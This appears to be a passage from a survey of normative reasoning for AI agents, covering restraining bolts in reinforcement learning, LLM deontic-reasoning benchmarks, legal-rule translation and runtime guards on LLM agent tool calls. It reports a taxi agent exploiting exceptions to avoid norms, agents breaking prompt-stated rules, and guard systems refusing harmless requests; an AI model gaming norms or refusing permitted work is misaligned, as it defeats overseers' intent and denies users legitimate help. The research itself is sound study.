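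The automaton also has to reset after a violation. Otherwise the merchant would receive the same punishment whatever it did next, and would have no reason to avoid a second dangerous area. To allow an exception, the designer adds a reward that cancels the punishment. In one test, where the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had been carrying none, it took wood exactly once.

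In another test, Neufeld and colleagues deducted 5 points if the merchant entered a dangerous area and 120 if it refused to surrender, values they had found by trial and error. They forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, which took it through one dangerous area. It gave up its goods there, as the contrary-to-duty obligation required, and avoided the second area even though that meant gathering fewer resources.

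### Deriving the punishments from a ranking

People usually know which of two norms matters more before they know how many points each is worth. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) therefore let the designer rank the norms, and they calculate the punishments from the ranking. The agent uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to learn one Q-value for its task and another for each norm.

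A small example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose reaching the market by sundown ranks above avoiding danger, and the merchant has three policies:

| Policy | Misses sundown | Dangerous areas entered | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | no | 1 | 40 |
| Long route | no | 2 | 90 |

The short route ranks highest because it meets the deadline with the fewest dangers. Let s be the punishment for missing sundown and d the punishment for each dangerous area. The short route beats the long one if 40 − d > 90 − 2d, so d must exceed 50. It beats staying at home if 40 − d > −s, so s must exceed d − 40. The smallest suitable punishments are therefore just over 50 for each dangerous area and just over 10 for missing sundown.

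Real problems have too many policies to list by hand. The convex hull value iteration algorithm finds every policy that is best under some choice of weights. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under a set of inequalities, then finds the smallest weights that make the desired policy the best one.

For the merchant's actual map, the calculation gave weights of 15.5 for reaching the market by sundown and 57.5 for avoiding danger. Reaching the market is the higher-ranked norm but has the smaller weight, as in the invented example. Each weight only has to outweigh the reward for breaking its norm, so it does not measure the norm's importance. The market norm needs less weight because the task already rewards selling goods there, whereas avoiding the second dangerous area means giving up a route with more resources. With these weights, the merchant passed through the one dangerous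 area it could not avoid, stayed out of the second and arrived before sunset. Under the ban on danger alone, it circled near its home until time ran out.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under the derived weights respects the ranking. It minimises expected violations of the highest norm, then, among policies that do so, violations of the next, and so on. The guarantee applies to discounted violations, so with γ = 0.9 a violation ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. An agent might therefore postpone a violation it could have prevented. For tasks that are certain to end, Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations.

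Separate Q-values also let a designer suspend a norm without retraining the agent. In one test, a permission to take wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and left the trees alone after that.

However, the calculation is slow and uses a lot of memory. It took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for the two norms about sundown and danger. The number of policies to compare can reach the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Five actions and ten states can already give almost ten million policies, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states.

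### Neural networks in place of a table

The merchant's Q-values fit in a table with an entry for each state and action, but larger problems need a neural network to estimate the values. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) combines restraining bolts with two common methods that use neural networks. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate Q-values, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

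They returned to Pac-Man and added a "hungry" norm, under which the player must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. A player that reaches 100 points must violate at least one of this norm and the vegan ban, and the researchers ranked the hungry norm higher. Another norm base added a duty to stop for one move after eating a ghost. The table shows average violations per game for agents that received a list of features, such as the ghosts' positions. Each row averages 20 trained policies, which played 10,000 games each.

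| Norms | Method | Hungry norm broken | Vegan norm broken | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% |
| Vegan and hungry | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Vegan and hungry | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |
| Vegan, hungry and stop | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% |
| Vegan, hungry and stop | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% |

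Both methods learned the vegan ban almost perfectly. Under the two conflicting norms, PPO did nearly what the ranking required, eating about one ghost per game. DQN mostly obeyed the lower-ranked ban and lost over 80% of its games. The comparison is a little unfair to DQN because the researchers had tuned these punishments for PPO, but DQN had also done much worse in earlier trials with punishments chosen by hand. DQN never broke the stopping duty, and PPO broke it about three times in 1,000 games.

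In a second experiment, DQN learned from images of the screen. It broke the vegan ban only 0.0009 times per game. It did less well when it was allowed to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, since scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to tell apart. Training failed on every norm base that combined the hungry norm with a ban. Neufeld and colleagues blame the delay between cause and punishment. The agent loses points for passing up a ghost only when its score reaches 100, long afterwards, but under the ban it is punished immediately for eating one.

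The game supplied the correct facts to the automata, and the agents received the automata's states along with each picture, so even these agents did not have to recognise violations from the images. A labelling function that made mistakes would punish innocent actions and miss real violations.

The closest alternative is OFTEN-DEEPRL, a 2025 system by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues that builds the policy fixes of Adam and Eiter into deep reinforcement learning. It needs a model of the game written in answer set programming, and it handles only norms that require the agent to maintain something. On the vegan norm it averaged 0.06 violations per game, several times as many as the agents with restraining bolts. When eating blue ghosts was permitted, it averaged 0.03, compared with 0.02 for PPO and 0.05 for DQN. It needed less training experience, but each training step took longer.

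### The car that never leaves the garage

The 2026 experiments also dropped the strict ranking of norms. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision that the car could avoid by staying in the garage. Under a strict ranking, no benefit to the passenger can outweigh even the smallest extra risk, so the car never leaves the garage.

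They instead score each policy by adding up its performance on the task and its compliance with each norm. Compliance is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means no violations, and the score multiplies it by bʷ, where w is the norm's rank. Suppose policy A complies 99% with the higher norm and 95% with the lower, while policy B complies 99.5% and 50%. If the ranks are 2 and 1 and both policies do the task equally well, the scores are:

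| b | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 + 9.5 = 108.5 | 99.5 + 5 = 104.5 |
| 100 | 9,900 + 95 = 9,995 | 9,950 + 50 = 10,000 |

A small b favours A, which complies slightly less with the higher norm but much more with the lower one, while a large b approaches the strict ranking and favours B. In Pac-Man, raising b likewise slightly improved compliance with the hungry norm but led to many more violations of the ban ranked below it.

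A search program then looked for the punishments whose policies scored best with b = 10. For each norm base, it tried 100 combinations and trained five policies on each. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search for one norm base needs roughly 2,500 hours. That is a lot of computing, but it is easy to split among many processors.

The garage example is a good argument against applying a strict ranking to risks. But Alcaraz objects that a sum makes norms negotiable, and as a compromise keeps the ranking but adds a margin of tolerance. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. With a margin of 0.3, the first two count as equally compliant, so the agent takes the second because its reward is higher. The designer still has to choose the margin, but in doing so at least specifies directly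 how much extra risk of a violation is acceptable.

### Putting the acceptable risk into the duty

A designer can also write the acceptable risk into the norm, for example as a duty to have at least a 99.9% probability of reaching the destination without a collision. Makarova and Abbas (2025) do this in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a version of stit logic, the logic of what an agent sees to. They note that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of a system's components.

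Their algorithm starts with a policy that fulfils the duty. In each state in turn, it considers only actions that keep the probability of success above the threshold, and it changes the policy if one of them brings more reward. It stops when no single change helps. In an example with four states, the agent had to reach one of them with a probability of at least 0.4. The first policy did so 44% of the time and was worth 69.98 points. After two changes, the agent always reached the state, and the policy was worth 71.05 points, the maximum possible.

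Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that fulfils the duty and cannot be improved by any single permitted change. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require several changes at once. In an example with six states, the algorithm got stuck in this way, and occasional random changes helped it escape. When the duty was to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

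The proof assumes that each permitted change preserves the duty, but the check uses the probability of success from the state where the change is made, not from the start. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the agent reaches a junction half the time, failing otherwise. At the junction, one action always succeeds, and another with a higher reward succeeds half the time. The second action passes the check because 0.5 is above 0.4, but the agent would then succeed only a quarter of the time overall. The algorithm as written would need an extra check from the starting state. It also requires the probabilities of all outcomes in advance, whereas the merchant and Pac-Man agents learned by trial and error.

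### Keeping the rule by escaping it

An agent can also avoid every violation and still defeat the purpose of a norm. Alcaraz found this while training a simulated taxi that moved around a grid, picked up a passenger and drove to a building. Models of the taxi company and the police, called avatars, supplied arguments about whether each norm applied. For instance, the taxi could break the speed limit if it was late. The program counted the taxi as late if it was carrying a passenger in the evening.

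The avatars are needed only during training, so their owners can remove them afterwards to protect private information and reconnect them to investigate an accident. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm called ARIA, which extracts the exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour and presents them as a graph of arguments, so that designers do not have to write every exception by hand. Learning the norms themselves from behaviour is harder, because a convenient habit can look like a duty. In Alcaraz's example, people who take the lift to the tenth floor are not obliged to.

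In one version of the game, the taxi received no penalty for waiting without a passenger. It learned to wait until evening before collecting its passenger, so that it could speed legally. It committed no violations and earned the highest possible reward. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to adopting a dog during the COVID-19 lockdowns to be allowed outside.

Using an exception is not always avoidance. Alcaraz accepts it in two situations:

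- Something outside the agent's control created the exception, and the agent has no fully compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent created the exception while pursuing a goal by compliant means, and could not have reached that goal otherwise.

Under the formal definition, an action is avoidance if either condition fails, so almost every use of an exception would count as avoidance. Alcaraz's explanation and tests make more sense if an action is avoidance only when both conditions fail.

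The remedy is to have the agent also learn how likely each action is to trigger an exception. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. The simplest version, Lex, first minimises violations, then minimises use of exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and only then maximises reward. Lex-C also gives priority to reaching goals and, after that, to complying with norms even when an exception applies. Lex-O adds an excuse for an agent that triggered an exception while pursuing another legitimate goal.

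Alcaraz tested them on six small decision problems without any randomness:

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's only road | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but there is a detour | take the detour | no | yes | yes |
| A household may buy extra power only if it uses too little of a shared supply | use the normal amount | yes | yes | yes |
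| The same, but using less lets it share power with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed if it is late | leave on time | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but waiting serves a crowded stop | wait, then shorten the next stop | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that just maximised reward behaved as desired only in the first case. The tram that could dawdle in order to speed faces much the same situation as the taxi, and all three versions made it leave on time. These results show that the rankings work as Alcaraz designed them to, but give little evidence about larger or less predictable environments, where an agent would have to learn all these predictions from experience.

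The fourth case also depends on a moral judgment. The household shares power with its neighbours and profits from the exception this creates. Alcaraz thinks the household should be free to do both, and suggests Lex-C to designers who disagree. No version takes the household's motive into account, so Lex-O would excuse it even if it shared the power only to be allowed to buy more. The methods also count an agent as responsible only for exceptions it triggers itself, and Alcaraz warns that two agents could each trigger the exception that exempts the other.

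## Can language models reason correctly about obligations?

People had to write the norms for Pac-Man, the merchant and the taxi in a form a program could use. A language model can read norms in ordinary English, which would save much of this work if the model drew the right conclusions from them. Some researchers ask models to reason about obligations directly, while others have models translate norms into logic and use a prover for the reasoning. Most of the detailed scores come from models released between 2023 and 2025. Models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so the kinds of error the earlier models made are more informative than their scores.

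### From "must" to "may"

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models released in 2024 could decide if a hypothesis follows from a premise. The 640 single-premise problems about obligation use 11 patterns of inference. Another 480 problems apply eight of the same patterns to epistemic reasoning, which concerns what is certain or possible. For example, "it is certain, so it is possible" has the same form as "it is obligatory, so it is permitted".

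The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the patterns when the prompt contained no worked examples. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of weights.

| Inference | Expected answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required, so may refrain | follows | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| Not permitted, so must refrain | follows | 72 | 77 | 85 | 93 | 67 |
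| Not permitted, so not required | follows | 100 | 82 | 100 | 87 | 93 |
| Required, so permitted | follows | 57 | 38 | 82 | 38 | 68 |
| Permitted, so required | does not follow | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Must do p, so must do p or q | does not follow | 40 | 50 | 10 | 53 | 68 |

GPT-4o always accepted the inference "not permitted, so not required" but accepted "required, so permitted" only 57% of the time. These results are inconsistent because the two inferences are logically equivalent. If everything required is permitted, then nothing forbidden can be required.

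The wording explains part of this. All five models were marked wrong for rejecting the inference from "You must follow the rules of the game" to "You can choose to follow the rules of the game". Their answer is defensible, because "can choose to" suggests that following the rules is optional. GPT-4o gave this reason when it explained its answer to a similar problem.

The models did better on a problem about driving. Its premises are that anyone who wants to drive must have a licence, and that you do not want to drive. It doesn't follow that you are not obliged to have one, because some other rule might require it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 correctly rejected this inference, while both Llama models accepted it.

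The last row of the table is Alf Ross's paradox of the letter. Standard deontic logic accepts this inference, but Ozeki and colleagues count it as invalid because people find it wrong. They count as valid the inference that someone who may travel to Japan or France may travel to Japan, which standard deontic logic does not allow. A perfect prover for that logic would therefore get both patterns wrong under their scoring. The models mostly accepted the inference about Japan, as people do, but they often accepted the one about the letter too, as standard deontic logic does.

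Giving GPT-4o one worked example of each pattern raised its overall score from 84% to 97%. These examples included the letter itself and its expected answer, so the model may only have matched the form of the sentences. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score only to 85%.

### Obligations compared with facts

On the single-premise problems, GPT-4o scored 84% for obligation and 94% for epistemic reasoning. Much of this gap comes from three extra patterns in the obligation problems, all involving "or". On the eight patterns that both sets share, GPT-4o scored 91% for obligation and 94% for epistemic reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B scored 92% on both, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on obligations. Only Phi-4 still had a large gap, with 83% for obligation and 92% for epistemic reasoning.

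GPT-4o did better on two-premise problems when they involved obligations (78% against 63%). Psychologists commonly assume that people also find rules easier to reason about. GPT-4o had more trouble with negation. Suppose all first-year students must submit assignments, and Mia is not required to submit any. It follows that Mia is not a first-year student, but GPT-4o accepted only 67% of inferences of this form. It made no mistakes when the premises said that someone was in the group and the conclusion was that they had the duty.

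The models also showed a content effect found in human reasoning, where people accept an argument more readily if they believe its conclusion. The patterns used believable sentences, sentences that contradict common sense (such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children") and sentences with made-up words. GPT-4o scored 94% on believable content and 72% on content that contradicts common sense. This comparison is slightly unfair because the letter pattern had no believable version, but without that pattern the scores are still 94% and 77%. Ozeki and colleagues describe Phi-4 as an exception, but their detailed results show the same effect, with scores of 88% and 76%.

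A model that monitors compliance also has to identify which cases could be violations. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on nine models with downloadable weights, using a card puzzle from psychology. In one problem, a guard is obliged to unlock a door if it is sunny. The cards are labeled "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving", and the model must choose which ones to check. The right choices are "sunny" and "guard leaving", because only those could reveal a violation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two Qwen3 models got it right. Four others, including Llama 3.3 70B, chose to check "guard unlocking the door", even though a guard who unlocks the door cannot be breaking the rule.

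### When the word "must" is enough

A model also has to recognise an obligation before it can reason from it. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether models identify obligations by a sentence's meaning or by words such as "must". One set of sentences describes everyday actions that involve no duty, such as playing with a boy's toy cars. In the other set, the speaker's role implies a duty, as when a laboratory technician keeps samples sealed until testing. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to about 445 sentences in each set and asked models whether each sentence was deontic. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers.

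| Model | Everyday action | With keyword | Duty from a role | With keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 98 | 6 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 96 | 23 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 86 | 6 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 54 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 89 | 90 | 100 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2 | 88 | 39 | 97 |

The keywords affect people too, but less. When 100 people rated how clearly everyday sentences implied an obligation, adding "must" raised their average rating from 1.9 to 3.3 out of 5. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

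The results for sentences without keywords may matter more for a machine. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the duties that came from a role, although people rated such sentences 3.1 out of 5 on average. A care robot that read its job description this way could overlook any duty not stated explicitly.

The everyday sentences provide weaker evidence of bias, because "I must play with the boy's cars" does state an obligation, if an odd one. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a Korean model, Exaone 8B, answered "no" to nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without a keyword. Other models still answered "yes" more often when the sentence contained a keyword. The researchers also wrote 110 scenarios involving conflicts, such as one in which a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank but has a family emergency.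 Adding "must" had no consistent effect on whether models said the volunteer had to keep the promise. The keywords therefore seem to affect how models label sentences more than how they resolve conflicts.

The proposed remedy is to give the model solved examples in which the keyword is a poor guide, and to ask it to explain its reasoning. Park and colleagues, for instance, labelled "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!" as not an obligation. With two positive and two negative examples, the average share of everyday sentences that models judged obligatory fell from 88% to 41%. Asking for reasons as well reduced it to 28%. The share fell to 8% for GPT-4o, but only to 47% for Qwen2 7B. The models still recognised about 95% of role-based duties in sentences that contained a keyword.

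Language models use words of obligation sparingly in their own writing. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that people giving advice used about 50 such words per 10,000, while eleven models used between 13 and 34.

### Translating a legal code

Real rules are longer and depend on one another. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems from law and policy, including US immigration. On the harder problems, the best of the models available in early 2026 scored 44.4% in one numerical set. In a set on housing, the best score was 46.6 out of 100 on a measure that gives each possible answer equal weight. A model can answer these problems directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Prolog applies the translated rules the same way every time, and a person can inspect each step, but a mistake in the translation will affect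 every answer that depends on it.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, studied such translations using the complaint-handling rules in Australia's consumer code for telecommunications. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, splits the code into short passages.
2. For each passage, a model names the relevant facts and actions, called atoms, such as "complaint" or "close the complaint".
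3. The model sets out which conditions lead to which conclusions.
4. It marks each conclusion as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition.
5. It writes the result as rules of defeasible deontic logic.

The code lets a supplier close a complaint only if the consumer agrees or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. A correct translation needs a general ban on closing complaints and a permission for each exception. One translation contained the permissions but omitted the ban, so a prover using it would never derive that a supplier is forbidden to close a complaint.

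To score a translation, Horner and colleagues first check whether it covers the whole passage. They then check each rule's syntax, meaning, deontic operator, conditions and choice of names, in that order. A rule that fails one check also fails all the later ones. Suppose a translation contains two rules. One passes all five checks, but the other has the wrong conditions, so it passes only three. The score is the average of 1 and 0.6, which is 0.8. If the translation also omits part of the passage, the score is halved to 0.4.

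They also compared the rules with an expert translation containing 52 rules. In the table, precision is the share of the model's rules that fully match an expert rule, and recall is the share of expert rules that the model found. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025.

| Model and method | Rules written | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
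| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| o4-mini, all passages at once | 47 | 36 | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-4o with extra training | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

In this comparison, the models never confused an obligation with a permission or a prohibition. Most of the remaining errors concerned how rules fit together:

- **Inconsistent names.** The experts used one atom for "resolvable within 15 days", while models invented several variants. A prover treats these as unrelated facts. When the researchers supplied a list of earlier names, models reused them more often, but frequently in the wrong places.
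- **Cross-references.** The models created an atom for "the supplier has complied with clause (c)", but no rule said when this was true. The permission that depended on it could therefore never apply.
- **Rankings.** Horner and colleagues left out the ranking of conflicting rules because their text needed it too rarely. A translation without one may leave the hardest part to a person.

The expert translation is also imperfect. Under the code, a supplier must explain its priorities to a consumer who wants a complaint treated as urgent. The experts omitted this case, so models lost marks for including it. In an earlier experiment that Horner and colleagues describe, three experienced people independently translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act, and only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on common terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A model that matches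 69% of one expert version may therefore do about as well as a second expert, although the two studies used different texts and measures.

### Are first-order rules enough?

The designer of a translation system must also choose how expressive its logic should be. First-order logic can make statements about all or some individuals. With a deontic operator added, "students must register before classes begin" becomes

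∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes))),

where ∀x means "for every x". Higher-order logic, which LogiKEy uses, can express more but is much harder to automate.

*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) examined whether a real institution's policies need the stronger logic. Its system used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to find 443 rules in 81 pages of policy from the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. The system turned 351 of them (79%) into valid first-order formulas, and a program used these to generate checks on the institute's records. For the registration rule, the check flags any student with no record of registering on time.

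None of the 443 rules appeared to need higher-order logic. An automatic search found no signs of it, and one researcher read the 92 rules that the system had failed to translate. Most of those were simply long or combined several clauses. This is good evidence about one university's policies, though the search covered only six kinds of higher-order statement and nobody independently repeated the reading.

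A system can represent each rule without being able to reason with all of them together. For example, the institute's registrar may waive a course prerequisite in cases of documented hardship. The system records 12 such exceptions, in which one rule overrides another, but it does not work out what follows from them. Kaewsawee and colleagues leave that to a future defeasible logic.

Recognising permissions was a larger problem than expressing them. Mistral 7B labelled 87% of the institute's rules correctly but mistook 22 of the 75 permissions for obligations. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, it missed almost every permission. Leases often say that a tenant "shall be entitled to" something, and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. This keyword bias matters in practice because a compliance program that relied on the model would treat a tenant's right as a duty.

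### Choosing a logic for each kind of problem

Farjami and colleagues compared four logics and found that standard deontic logic did best overall, but their results were less uniform when separated by type of problem. The table shows how many explanations the prover accepted when GPT-4o was the translator.

| Type of problem | Total | First-order logic | Standard deontic logic | Logic of ranked worlds | Carmo and Jones |
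|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Common sense | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Reasoning by default | 17 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Necessity and obligation | 24 | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| Bioethics | 47 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |

First-order logic did best on common sense and very badly on bioethics. It has no built-in link between obligation and permission, so the model had to state each step from one to the other as an extra premise. Standard deontic logic includes the step from "required" to "permitted" as an axiom, which is useful because GPT-4o often rejected that step when it reasoned without a prover.

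With GPT-4o as the translator, Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional duties did best on bioethics, but only by three problems. With a DeepSeek model, standard deontic logic was ahead by one. The results therefore support using a deontic logic over an ordinary one much more strongly than they support choosing one of these two deontic logics over the other.

In the case of the feverish patient who refuses a life-saving treatment, Carmo and Jones's logic was the only one with which GPT-4o produced an explanation that the prover accepted. The first attempt failed because no premise connected the patient's confusion to a duty to treat. GPT-4o then added a premise that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. This premise is the main moral judgment in the case, and GPT-4o added it to complete the proof. The prover can confirm that the duty to treat follows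 from the premise, but a doctor or ethicist still has to decide whether the premise is true.

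## What can explicit rules add to agents run by language models?

A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, programs that can, for example, refund a ticket, send a message or open a patient's record. The developer can write the agent's duties into its prompt and rely on the model to follow them, or have a separate program check each tool call before it takes effect, like the supervisor that filtered Pac-Man's moves.

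Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested both approaches on three benchmarks. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. For example, an airline agent could cancel a flight that had already taken place. Checks on the tool calls eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because a blocked call prompted them to try something else. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 also cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20% on the benchmark with the airline agent. But a company that handles patients' records may not be able to accept even a small share of such runs.

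Most of these checks need no deontic logic. Explicit checks could enforce 74% of the requirements that Hong and colleagues analysed, and 95% of the enforceable ones needed only a simple check, such as comparing a tool call with a database entry. About 4% of all the requirements needed more elaborate methods, and no such check could enforce the remaining 26%. A richer logic is therefore worth adding only if it can express duties that a simple check can't. Such duties may be more common in real companies than in benchmarks, since 85% of the 80 safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed stated no verifiable requirements.

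### Duties that follow from a permitted action

A company may want to allow an action but attach a duty to it, such as allowing a large payment but requiring that it be reported afterwards. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, propose a system called AgenticRei for this purpose. It uses Rei, a policy language based on deontic logic. Rei has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and "dispensations", which waive an obligation. Policy writers can also state which rule prevails when two conflict.

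AgenticRei intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent, and reduces each to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A reasoner outside the language model compares this with the policy. The system either allows the action, with any duties attached to it, or blocks it and gives the agent the reason. If the reasoner fails or finds no applicable rule, the system blocks the action.

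One of the examples is an agent that makes payments for a company:

- The agent must not make high-value payments on its own.
- It may make a payment that the treasury has approved, and this permission outranks the prohibition.
- After making an approved payment, it must file a report with the US financial authorities within 15 days.
- It need not file the report if the other party is legally exempt.

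The published rules give these results:

| Payment | Treasury approval | Other party exempt | Result | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value | no | no | blocked | – |
| High-value | yes | no | allowed | yes |
| High-value | yes | yes | allowed | no |
| Small | yes | no | allowed | yes |
| Small | no | no | blocked | – |

The last two rows are probably not what Joshi and colleagues intended. The researchers describe the report as a duty for payments above a legal threshold, but their rules require it for every approved payment. Also, no rule permits small payments without approval, so the default blocks them. A person can find both slips by reading the policy, which is one advantage of writing it as explicit rules.

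Companies already use permit-or-deny languages such as Rego and Cedar, which handle simple permissions and prohibitions just as well. But these languages can't state a duty that arises because the system allowed an action, or waive such a duty. If an allowed action must be reported, for example, whoever writes the rules has to add a separate rule that checks later whether the report exists. Joshi and colleagues say these languages also can't express a ranking of rules, since in Cedar a prohibition always defeats a permission. This is less convincing, because the exception could be written into the prohibition ("no high-value payments without approval"). A separate ranking is still easier to maintain, and a log can record which rule prevailed.

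AgenticRei can block an unapproved payment, but it can't make the agent file a required report. It records the duty to file and the deadline, informs the agent, and raises an alert if the deadline passes. The duty to file is therefore a norm that the agent can break, while the ban on unapproved payments works as a constraint.

Joshi and colleagues measured only the system's speed. On one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, of which the reasoner took less than one. They illustrate everything else with sample policies. Their prototype checks an approval by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a signature. It is still unknown how many violations the system would prevent in practice and how many legitimate actions it would block.

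### Rules over uncertain facts

A tool call has a fixed format, so a program can read the amount of a payment directly. It is much harder for a program to determine whether an answer written in English helps someone commit a crime. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate such facts and a logic program to draw conclusions from them.

Before the system runs, a language model or a person translates a written policy into a list of facts to look for, such as "the response refuses the request", and rules that combine them. For each request, the main model drafts an answer. A model then judges whether each fact is true, and the system converts that model's relative preference for "True" over "False" into a probability. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, calculates the probability that each rule applies. If a rule about unsafe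 answers has a probability above 50%, the main model has to refuse or rewrite its answer. If only a rule about needless refusals is above 50%, the main model has to answer helpfully.

In one example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the main model refuses. The system gives a probability of 0.867 that the answer is a refusal and 0.621 that the context is harmless. The rule for needless refusals applies when both are true, so its probability is about 0.867 × 0.621 = 0.54, and the model has to answer the question.

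Multiplying probabilities means that if a ban has three independent conditions and each is 75% likely, the ban is only 42% likely to apply and falls below the threshold. Adding a condition to make a ban more precise also makes it harder to trigger, even when each condition probably holds.

Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. All four methods in the table used Phi-3, a small model from 2024, and a different model graded the answers.

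| Method | Harmless requests refused or limited | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 5 (2.0%) | 44 (22.0%) |
| Policy in the prompt | 83 (33.2%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| Language model as judge | 13 (5.2%) | 12 (6.0%) |
| PL-Guard | 36 (14.4%) | 1 (0.5%) |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but needlessly refused 23 more requests. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers are serious enough. But the experiment used only one threshold for PL-Guard and one set of instructions for the judge, so a judge with stricter instructions might have achieved the same result. More detailed policies seemed to help a little. PL-Guard answered four harmful requests with four facts and one with either 16 or 24 facts, but this difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

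### Learning from a person's reasons

Both of these systems require somebody to write the rules and priorities in advance. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Kevin Baum and colleagues use John Horty's logic of reasons to let an agent learn them from criticism. Their agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into someone on the bridge, that person falls into the water, and people can also fall in by themselves. Anyone in the water drowns unless the agent pulls them out.

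Suppose the agent has one rule to wait when someone is on the bridge and another to rescue anyone who is drowning, but doesn't rank them. If it can't do both, it picks one at random. If it waits, a "moral judge" tells it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The program adds the rescue rule if it is missing and ranks it above every rule the agent was following at the time.

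The last step can add a ranking that the feedback doesn't support. Suppose the agent is waiting for someone to cross a slippery bridge, and the judge points out that it should also have warned them. The agent then ranks warning above waiting, although it could have done both. If it later has to step onto the bridge to give a warning, it may push someone into the water. In Canavotto and Horty's work on precedents, which inspired the method, a reason outranks only the considerations on the opposing side. Baum and colleagues also leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

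Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested such an agent. The judge was a program with fixed rules that taught the agent to put rescue first. Dargasz compared this agent with one trained on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing people. Each agent played 1,000 games.

| Agent | Packages delivered | Games with someone in the water | Games with a rescue | People pushed in |
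|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Combined reward | 1,000 | 874 | 874 | 0 |

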